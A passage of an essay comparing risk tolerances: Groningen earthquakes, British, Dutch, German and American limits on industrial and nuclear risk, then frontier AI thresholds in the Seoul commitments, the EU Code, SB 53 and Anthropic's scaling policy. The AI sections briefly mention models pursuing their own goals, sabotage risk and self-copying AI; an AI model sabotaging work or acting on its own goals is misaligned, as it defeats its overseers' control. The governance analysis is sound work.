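In January 2018 another strong earthquake hit the village of Zeerijp, and in March the government decided to end gas production by 2030. Lower production would mean fewer and weaker earthquakes, so the calculated risk fell and fewer houses were expected to exceed the limit. The government paused work on nearly 1,600 homes whose owners had been expecting it, though it later let the work go ahead. The pause followed from the limit, because the money could be better spent on houses that still exceeded it. But to the owners it looked as if the government had broken a promise because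 the inputs to a risk model had changed.

The limit influenced production more indirectly. Ministers lowered the production ceiling in steps, to 21.6 billion cubic metres by 2017, but they also considered how much gas households and industry needed. They expected strengthening to bring houses within the limit while production continued. In November 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the decision on production. It found that the minister had not adequately explained why the risk was acceptable while so many houses still needed strengthening, or what could be done to reduce demand for gas. Regular production stopped on 1 October 2023.

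### Whether the number or the institutions failed

The parliamentary inquiry into Groningen published its report, *Groningers boven gas* ("Groningers before gas"), in February 2023. It concluded that the state and the oil companies had put revenue and security of supply first and had structurally ignored the interests of the people of Groningen, with disastrous consequences for them. Ministers had used security of supply to justify keeping production high without properly investigating how much gas the country could do without. The inquiry said the Netherlands owed Groningen a debt of honour.

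On this reading, the institutions failed and the choice of limit hardly mattered. The timing supports this, since the most criticised decision, to keep producing gas at a high rate after the regulator's warning, came two years before there was a limit. Once a limit existed, the authorities did not bring houses within it on time. A limit of 1 in a million would have done little for people still waiting to be brought below 1 in 100,000. The state also had to protect the residents while benefiting most from the gas, which would have made any limit it chose hard to trust. HSE never had a comparable stake in the plants it regulated.

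The limit itself was also questionable. It was looser than the limit for factories, for reasons that did not fit a man-made hazard very well. It ignored damage, stress and the loss of a home's value, which were what most residents suffered. It also required more precision than the science could provide. *Physical Safety* (van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues, 2012), a study by the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, reserves the word "risk" for dangers whose probability and effects are sufficiently known and undisputed. It uses "uncertainty" for cases where knowledge is faulty or values conflict, and says the authorities should then investigate further and talk to the people concerned before settling on a policy. In Groningen, the estimates changed with each version of the model, and people also disagreed about values.

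*Uncertain Safety* (2009), an earlier report from the same council, the WRR, had recommended treating such cases differently. It proposed a legal duty to look actively for uncertainties, with help from non-experts, who may notice problems that experts have missed. Residents who reported cracked walls were providing this kind of help. But because most cracks do not kill anyone, a limit on the probability of death gave officials no particular reason to listen to them.

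The case against the institutions is stronger than the case against the limit. A government that put the residents first could have used the same limit, paid for damage separately and generously, and cut production when the regulator asked. A better limit would not have made the Dutch government do any of this. Much the same is true of Enschede, where the city did not enforce the permits it had issued.

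But the court's 2017 decision is a reason not to dismiss the limit. Before the limit existed, residents who thought the danger too great could only set their opinion against the minister's. Afterwards, judges could ask the minister why gas production continued at that rate when thousands of houses might not meet his own standard.

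## Why countries set different limits for the same hazard

The invented plant from the first section would pass the British test for major accidents and fail the Dutch one. Its only accident with 50 or more deaths is the gas cloud, which has a frequency of 1 in a million a year. That is 200 times lower than HSE's criterion but above the Dutch limit of once in 2.5 million years. At 50 deaths, the British figure is therefore 500 times higher than the Dutch one.

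| Yearly risk of | The plant | British figure | Dutch figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more deaths | 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Death of the woman at the fence | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

The British figures for 10 and 100 deaths come from the limit line that HSE drew through the 50-death point and later withdrew. The Dutch line is steeper, so the gap between the two countries' limits widens from a factor of 100 at 10 deaths to 10,000 at 1,000 deaths. Ale (2005), in *Risk is of all Time*, recalls that slopes in the technical literature of the time ranged from 1.2 to 2, and that the Dutch chose 2. If they had drawn a line with a slope of 1.2 from the same 10-death point, the gap at 50 deaths would have been a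 factor of about 140 instead of 500.

### What an operator must do below the limit

The table makes Dutch policy look much stricter than it is. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, warned that even identical criteria can mean different things in Britain and the Netherlands, because each country's criteria come from its own legal and political history. He was surprised that land use and levels of risk were nevertheless very similar in the two countries.

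Limits differ partly because a Dutch authority may approve a plant above the societal-risk line if it publicly explains why, while a British operator must keep reducing risk even below the limit. *Living with legacy risk*, by Ale, Hartford and Slater, connects the British duty with the common law. Dutch law follows the Roman tradition, in which people may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a company that meets the limits can largely count on getting its permit. In Britain the statute imposes a general duty, and judges decide what it requires in each case. HSE negotiates improvements with the operator and uses its powers to compel them only if needed. An operator whose plant meets every published figure may still have to convince a court that it could not reasonably have done more.

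The Dutch formally have a similar duty, to make risks as low as reasonably achievable. Ale and his co-authors read "achievable" as more demanding than "practicable", because it can require a solution designed for a single plant, whereas a practicable solution should also work elsewhere and preferably have been tried before.

But according to Jongejan, Dutch companies and councils have become reluctant to reduce risk below the legal limits. If a company makes its plant safer, the zone in which the council must restrict building shrinks, and new residents may move in close enough to complain about noise and smoke. If a council asks for a wider zone, it loses building land. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed to give its road tankers a heat-resistant coating, which makes an explosion less likely. The official safety distances around filling stations then shrank, so councils could build closer to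 them.

The British system is stricter than the Dutch one when safety improvements are cheap, but less strict when they are expensive. At the invented plant in the first section, detectors that halved the frequency of the explosion were worth about £5,300, so a British owner facing a multiplier of three would have to install them at any cost up to about £16,000. The detectors would cut the woman's risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in a million. If her home counts as a vulnerable building, that risk is still above the binding Dutch limit, so a Dutch owner might have to install them even at £100,000 and then do more. Once the explosion was four times rarer than it was originally, her risk would be 1 in a million and the Dutch owner could usually stop. The British owner would have to keep making improvements for as long as the next one was cheap enough.

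British and Dutch limits lead to the most similar results for new housing. Suppose a developer wants to build five hundred houses where the individual risk is above 1 in a million. Dutch law forbids them. In Britain, HSE advised against housing that would expose more than 75 people to a risk above that level, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 survey, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. HSE had no veto, but government guidance told councils not to override its advice "without the most careful consideration". The houses would probably not be built in either country, even though the British limit for the public is a hundred times looser than the Dutch one.

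HSE's planning advice does not apply to houses that already stand near a plant, and British law lets the operator leave a risk as it is if reducing it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ale and colleagues call this a convenient approach to old hazards because it allows the regulator to accept the existing situation. The Dutch limit, at least formally, requires the authorities to reduce the risk or remove the homes.

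The similar results may also have little to do with either country's limits. Jongejan reports that some people in the field expect industry standards to keep the risk to neighbours extremely low even without an individual limit, while others think the risk would rise sharply without one. If the first group is right, British and Dutch plants are about equally safe because they use much the same equipment and codes.

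### Pressure or predictability

The British duty keeps pressure on operators, but it makes decisions hard to predict. Ale and colleagues complain that everything is open to negotiation and that either side can reopen a question after HSE has decided it. They guess that the British authorities published boundaries in the 1980s for fear that a court might stop the nuclear programme, but Layfield's request for published guidelines is enough to explain the decision.

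Critics of fixed limits say companies will let their risks rise to whatever the law permits. Ale and colleagues answer with the example of speed limits, which make roads safer overall even though some people drive at the maximum when they should slow down. They add that a duty without a firm limit can come to mean "As Large As Regulators Allow". The speed limit example is a fair defence of having a maximum, but the LPG tanker case supports the critics, because the industry reduced a risk and the rules let councils use up the safety gain.

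Britain may soon move towards the Dutch model for nuclear power. Fingleton's proposal would normally end an operator's duty to reduce a risk once that risk was broadly acceptable. This would give operators a stopping point, though at the bottom of the tolerable region rather than at the limit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, his review found that companies applying the duty plant by plant often neglect the "portfolio view", including the risks of delay and inaction.

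The European Commission had a different complaint, that the British duty required too little of employers. New Law Journal reported that the Commission took Britain to court over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", arguing that they limited employers' obligations in a way that a European directive on safety at work did not allow. According to the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, Britain argued partly that the clause belonged to a legal system that prevented accidents more effectively than those of other EU countries, and it had figures to support this. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in 2007.

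A limit also depends on the rules around it. The Danish agency expected most risks to end up at least ten times lower than its recommended criteria wherever operators also followed the duty to reduce them. A country that copied the Danish figures without the duty could therefore end up with ten times the risk the agency expected. The Dutch labour ministry seems to have understood this when it was planning risk criteria for workers. It commissioned Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) to describe the whole British system of regulation, including the problems in running it. Even within Britain, the figures do not transfer automatically from one industry to another. HSE wrote in 1992 that other industries were adopting the approach of its nuclear document, but that this did not mean precisely the same limits for all risks.

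### Flanders and Germany

Legal tradition helps to explain how countries treat risks below a limit, but not how high they set it. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, also has a Roman legal tradition, and its societal-risk line has the same slope as the Dutch one but is ten times higher. The invented plant would pass the Flemish limit at 10 deaths, lie exactly on the line at 100, and exceed it by a factor of four at 200. For schools, hospitals and nursing homes, however, Flanders limits individual risk to 1 in 10 million a year, ten times stricter than the Dutch limit.

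The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found no specific argument for a slope of 2, because nobody can quantify the extra harm done by a large accident. The countries it surveyed agreed much more closely on individual risk, and most of those with a figure used about 1 in a million for ordinary residents. The agency justified this level as 1 per cent of the death rate among girls aged 6 to 12. People usually give the same argument for the Dutch limit, so the two figures are not independent. In Britain, 1 in a million is the level where HSE starts to restrict large housing projects, but the limit is 1 in 10,000.

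Germany's 2005 guidelines for planning near hazardous plants use a standard accident instead of probabilities. They assume that a pipe 25 millimetres wide breaks in average weather and that any flammable gas ignites at once. Engineers then calculate how far away the heat, blast or poison could still do harm. For toxic gases, the threshold is a concentration that almost anyone could breathe for an hour without permanent injury or losing the ability to escape. If planners know only which substance a site will hold, they can use a table of distances, which range from 200 metres for substances such as ethylene oxide to 1,500 metres for chlorine.

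Under these rules, the company would have to keep the invented plant the same distance from houses even if it made the gas cloud ten times rarer. The man who lives two kilometres away would be beyond even the longest distance in the table, although the cloud could kill him. The guidelines do not cover accidents larger than the standard one, such as the collapse of a whole tank. The Danish agency objected that planning only for a standard accident amounts to denying that worse ones can happen.

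The German method still involves some judgement about probability. Whoever based the plan on a broken pipe rather than a collapsed tank decided that a collapse was too unlikely to plan for, but did not have to say how unlikely. However, the rules for choosing the accident are explicit, and residents can check a distance on a map, whereas they would need an expert to check a claim that their risk is 1 in a million. Even the Dutch, when they prescribed a single method for such calculations, considered it more important that results be comparable than correct in absolute terms, according to the Danish agency.

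Dutch limits also vary by hazard, and money explains much of the variation. Ale and colleagues say the limits for floods and for the Groningen earthquakes are ten times looser than the one for factories simply because of "available budgets". Meeting the factory limit in Groningen would have meant demolishing and rebuilding existing houses. When the government set the flood limit in 2013, it argued that floods have a natural cause and that reducing the risk further would cost too much. By then the country was spending about 0.15 per cent of its national income on flood defences, compared with the 0.5 per cent that the Delta Committee had thought reasonable after the 1953 flood. Governments partly decide for themselves what they can afford, so whether a safety measure is too expensive is a policy judgment, as is whether a risk is too high.

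### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent longer consulting on its figures than the British did. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it held workshops in 1981 and published draft safety goals for comment in 1982. It tried out a revised version for two years from 1983 and adopted the final policy statement in August 1986.

The statement sets out two qualitative aims. Nuclear power stations should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical goals then limit the added risk to 0.1 per cent of what people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a station, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent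 of the risk of being killed in all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the station should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year.

The NRC's standard compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, whereas HSE left the alternatives to Parliament. But the NRC's 0.1 per cent is as much a choice as the Dutch 1 per cent, and it stayed the same through the years of comment and trial. The NRC did change the area over which it averaged the cancer risk. The trial version counted everyone within 50 miles, including many people whose exposure would be very small, and the final version counted only those within ten miles.

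The NRC could take its time consulting partly because less depended on the result. It uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and a nuclear plant does not break the law by missing them.

Averaging over ten miles can still hide large differences in individual risk. Suppose 1,000 people live in the area. The station exposes 990 of them to a 1 in a million yearly risk of fatal cancer, and the other ten, who live downwind, to a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average is just under 1 in 500,000, so the station meets the goal, even though ten people bear about fifty times the average risk.

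### Risks that some people bear for others

A lower average risk would not fully answer the complaint of the ten people downwind. They bear most of the danger without having been asked whether they agreed, while people far away use most of the electricity. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed this objection in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Adding up everybody's risks and benefits treats a benefit to one person as if it could cancel a danger to another. Hansson starts instead from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could justify overriding it.

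The first reply is that a good system limits the risk to each individual as well as the total. In 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended that operators keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, but within restrictions on the dose or risk to any one person, to limit the unfairness that weighing costs against benefits can cause (reproduced by the European ALARA Network). The British and Dutch limits on individual risk would both protect the ten people better than the American average, though the British limit would do so only barely, since 1 in 10,000 is exactly the most it allows.

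Jongejan would rely on the individual-risk limit to ensure fairness, and argues that demanding the same societal-risk line everywhere "is to confuse equity and efficiency". He gives the example of transporting dangerous goods, where the Dutch line applied to each kilometre of a route. On one 25-kilometre route, the risk on every kilometre is exactly at the line. On another, the risk is five times the line on one kilometre and low on the other 24. Only the second route breaks the rule, but its total risk is much lower, so a government that wanted to save lives would choose it.

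The argument is sound for the total. The people beside the one bad kilometre can still ask why the danger should be concentrated on them. The individual limit only partly addresses this objection, because it caps each person's risk but does nothing about inequality below the cap. In the invented plant example, the woman at the fence bears 250 times the risk of the man two kilometres away, yet both are well within the British limit. A report by RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, described a choice between spending money where it prevents the most harm and guaranteeing everyone the same protection. Where the guarantee would be very expensive, RIVM left the decision to politicians.

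Efficiency also depends on who starts with which rights. Jongejan points out that people usually demand more money to accept a danger than they would pay to avoid it. Suppose a company and its neighbours could bargain freely. If the neighbours had a right to safety, the company would have to buy their agreement at a high price. If the company had a right to operate, the neighbours would have to pay it to reduce the risk, and they could offer only what they could afford. The first bargain would normally produce a safer plant, but both would count as efficient. So economists cannot calculate the efficient limit until somebody has decided who holds these rights, and countries can reasonably disagree about that.

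Compensation is the obvious remedy if the objection is that some people lose so that others can gain. American studies that Jongejan cites found mixed results. Compensation can reduce opposition to an unwanted plant, but for nuclear waste it sometimes made opposition stronger, because people saw the money as a bribe. The Dutch town of Dordrecht received €6 million for its emergency services because it gained nothing directly from the trains that carried dangerous goods through it. The money made an accident easier to deal with, but the trains still came through and the town still could not build on some of its land. In 2006 the government instead removed the danger by ending the regular transport of chlorine by rail, after paying the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million of taxpayers' money to move its production.

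Requiring every neighbour's actual consent has a different problem, because any one of them could then stop a factory, railway or hospital incinerator. Hansson accepts that this would make social life impossible. He proposes instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. This test is harder to apply to Canvey Island, whose residents carried far more industrial risk than most people in the country but did not get correspondingly more of the gas. Defenders of the plants could point to the jobs there, but not every resident had one.

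French practice gives residents a limited form of consent, but no veto. According to the Danish agency, local people help draw up the safety plan for the area around a hazardous plant. The authorities can force owners to sell their homes in the most dangerous zones, and owners in a somewhat wider area can require the authorities to buy theirs. Owners in the wider area who stay have therefore had an alternative, provided the price is enough for a similar home elsewhere, but tenants don't have this option because they have no home to sell.

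Ale and colleagues also recommend discussion with everyone affected, at least for old dams and other structures that are hard to replace. Such discussion works only if the participants trust each other and the outcome is open. They write that during the decades of argument over expanding the airport near Amsterdam, joint committees never lasted long because residents kept discovering that the authorities had already agreed to the expansion.

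## Frontier AI: the risk tolerances stated so far

The British, Dutch and American limits differ greatly, but each combines a harm with a probability. None of the main agreements, laws and company policies on frontier AI does this. They specify which capabilities a model must not have without safeguards, or how bad a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely a disaster is allowed to be. The companies also write most of the thresholds themselves. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and weigh it against the benefits. AI developers mostly govern themselves.

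### Capability, risk and severity

A risk threshold specifies both a probability and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of a 2025 workshop, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration's threshold for aircraft. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

A capability threshold instead specifies what an AI system is able to do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets one in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models with this ability, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, continual testing of those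 filters, and security controls.

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's 50-death criterion uses almost the same number of people but also sets a maximum frequency, which California does not.

Estimating the risk from a capability requires several more numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model then adds 0.009 successful attacks a year, or about one every 110 years. If safeguards stop 99 in 100 of these people from getting the model's help, the added risk falls to about one attack every 11,000 years. If a hundred people try instead of ten, the added risk is ten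 times higher. A capability threshold indicates roughly how much the model helps, but not how many people will try. Two companies with the same threshold may therefore impose very different risks.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes two further kinds of threshold. One is the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that need closer attention. The other is a red line, an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable. In 2024, for example, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed a red line against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Usage varies, and OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what most others call capability thresholds.

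### What companies promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. The UK government expected the companies to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

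The promise sounds like HSE's upper boundary, except that HSE's boundary was the same for every company, while at Seoul each company was free to choose its own. A footnote to the commitments, which the forum post *New voluntary commitments* reproduces in full, lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use it. A company could therefore say what it would find intolerable without estimating any probability.

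The companies also agreed to explain how they set their thresholds and to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They mentioned the public only in promising to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks and the adequacy of a company's framework. The forum post's author welcomed the commitments but pointed out that they did not cover where the thresholds should lie or whether the safeguards were sufficient, which the author called "absolutely crucial".

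Governments also made a commitment at the summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have stopped companies from choosing their own, but the ministers agreed only to work on proposals.

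### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than Seoul because it is tied to a law. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although signing does not itself prove compliance. The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and aims to ensure that their "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, are acceptable.

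The text of the chapter, which is also available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a company decides this:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and develops scenarios for each.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
3. It defines tiers for each risk, based on measurable capabilities of the model. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
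4. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method ensures that they are.
5. It adds a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people manage to get round.
6. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and assesses the risks again.

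Before releasing a model, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

A company can complete the second step in words, although the step seems to require a numerical probability. It may rate a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely with a high impact. One company could use "unlikely" for a chance of 1 in 20 and another for 1 in 10,000, and their entries would look the same. A company may also give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but the chapter does not specify which percentages would be too high.

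This is close to the Dutch duty to account for societal risk, because an AI company can release a model if it justifies the risk. But a Dutch council had to compare its plan with a published line, while an AI company writes the standard it judges itself against. Even with a published line, Dutch councils often accounted for the risk badly. The AI Office probably reads companies' justifications more closely than anyone read those of most councils, since it receives each company's full safety framework and deals with few companies. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 would be subject to these obligations.

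Those drafters were independent experts appointed by the Commission. They worked for nine months and revised the text in response to companies, civil society and other experts. Outsiders therefore helped design the procedure, but the companies choose the tiers. The chapter lists interviews with lay people and community consultations among the ways to learn about a model's effects, but it does not call for companies to find out how much risk people would accept. A company must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but it may answer that they do not.

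The company can change its criteria later, but it must record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The drafters wanted the Commission to review the chapter itself regularly, for instance every two years.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The framework has to cover dangers that meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not specify how probable it must be to qualify, and it does not forbid a model whose risk is too high.

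New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Later amendments largely replaced this with text from California's law. Courts would have had to decide case by case what "unreasonable" meant, much as British courts do with "reasonably practicable".

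These figures have a better claim to public endorsement than any company's threshold, because elected legislators adopted them and only they can change them. But the legislators defined only what counts as a disaster. A voter can agree that 50 deaths would be a catastrophe without accepting any particular chance of one, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

The companies do not necessarily use California's definition in their own policies. Anthropic addresses that definition in a separate document. Its own policy covers existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its threshold for novel biological weapons concerns events comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people, more than 100,000 times California's figure. A company could therefore describe its catastrophic risk as low under its own policy even if the risk of an incident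 that killed a few hundred people was much higher.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, whereas HSE's limits for individual risk have not changed since 1992. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

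Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. Each report must give an overall assessment of the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but its policy neither requires a probability nor sets a maximum. The chief executive and the scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

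HSE estimated the risks of nuclear power but thought Parliament should weigh them against the benefits. At Anthropic, the same people do both, and the company earns money from the models they approve. The problem was similar in Groningen, where for years the company that sold the gas calculated the risks.

The policy has some protections against this. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The trust can demand an outside review by people with no financial interest in the company, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the company has to commission a review only if a model is capable enough to automate AI research and the published report leaves out important information. About once a year, an outside body also checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

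### A pause that depends on competitors

The original policy came closer to a limit in HSE's sense. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company would have had to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

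Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. The company now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- It has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
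- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If some competitors are careless and close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

The company's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. An operator at Canvey could not have argued this way, because closing the British Gas terminal would have made the islanders safer whatever the neighbouring companies did. Whether a pause by one AI company would also make people safer depends on facts that are hard to establish, such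 as how much it would slow competitors and how much good the careful company does by staying ahead.

Even if Anthropic is right about those facts, its commitment is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Each company in a close race can make the same argument about the others, so the argument supports a limit that binds all of them at once. Anthropic itself writes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

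The policy also allows the company to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger others already create. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. HSE's criterion for major accidents did not allow this argument, because it applied to each company's site separately. For the same reason, it did not limit the total risk from neighbouring sites, which is the kind of risk that concerns Anthropic.

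Anthropic's old commitment to pause was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The public could read the commitment to pause but could not enforce it or stop Anthropic from changing it.

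### When a model approaches a threshold

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached one of the old thresholds, roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. The response was cautious, but the case also shows a weakness of capability thresholds. Companies prefer them partly because testing a model's abilities is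 easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, and that advantage shrinks as a model approaches the threshold.

The threshold in the new policy is higher and no easier to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles from its previous level, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the usual yearly gain is a factor of 9, the threshold would be a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

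Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline, so that the overall rate stays the same. It decided that this would not meet the definition, although AI might then be responsible for most of the progress. The company says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

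Anthropic's requirements for testing changed in a similar way. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests were not designed to establish the required safety buffer. It thought these lapses had posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three and dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet predict it reliably. Both changes may have been sensible, but they loosened rules that Anthropic had fallen short of, whereas Britain's nuclear inspectors tightened some of their objectives when the industry improved.

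OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. According to Schuett and colleagues, the two companies' 2025 frameworks included commitments to pause if adequate safeguards were not possible, similar to Anthropic's at the time. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but again it gave no probability for such harm. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic made its own commitments depend on competitors ten months later.

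The main documents compare as follows.

| | Who chose the threshold | Who had a say | Who can change it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | "Trusted actors", including governments as appropriate | Each company, with public reasons | Optional |
| EU Code | Each company, by a common procedure | Outsiders on the procedure, and on the tiers if the company wishes | Each company, which must notify the AI Office | Required as an estimate, but words are enough |
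| California's SB 53 | The legislature | Participants in the legislative process | The legislature | None |
| Anthropic's policy | The company | The trust and, on risk reports, usually outside experts | The board, after consulting the trust | None |

### What experts told the OECD

The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* opened in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. The organisers acknowledged criticism that existing thresholds, many of them based on amounts of computing, were somewhat arbitrary. They asked what kinds of threshold would be useful, how governments or companies could set them, and what should happen when a system exceeds one.

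The OECD's consultation was open to anyone online, but only 45 people took part. That is more than HSE's 1988 consultation drew, but far fewer than its 1999 one. The OECD advertised it on its AI website, by email and on LinkedIn, so it probably reached few people outside the field. Eight participants stressed that the public should be consulted on thresholds, and 12 stressed assessment by experts. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

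The OECD also invited 379 experts to complete a survey, and Schuett and colleagues analysed the responses of the 166 who answered at least part of it. These respondents came from government, business, universities and civil society. Almost half of those who named their country lived in the United States or Britain. They rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

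| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | -0.42 |
| Panels of companies, governments, affected people and others should set them | 1.08 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
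| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should draw on thresholds in other dangerous industries | 0.61 |
| They should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| They should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | -0.02 |

The experts thus rejected the current arrangement, in which companies set their own thresholds, and supported something very like HSE's three regions. They were much less sure how to set the boundaries. On average they neither supported nor opposed basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life, as HSE did for much of its scale. They mildly favoured borrowing from other industries, but anyone who borrows the figure of 1 in 10,000 a year from British nuclear policy also relies on the comparison with dangerous jobs used to justify it.

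They also wanted more input from academics (1.43) and AI companies (1.12) than from the public (0.66), partly because some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute. The people most affected by the risks scored 1.04. It is hard to say who these people are for frontier AI, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack could harm people anywhere, not just those living near a particular site.

Participants from companies were less in favor of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds than the other participants were (an average of -0.08, compared with 0.70). Doing so would require a company to say how much risk its capability thresholds allow. The difference may reflect self-interest, or better knowledge of how unreliable the risk estimates are. The experts as a whole agreed strongly that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and were evenly balanced on whether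 a model above a risk threshold should automatically be kept off the market.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask experts whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are good. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kind of threshold experts prefer than of how many want one.

### The workshop with nuclear and aviation experts

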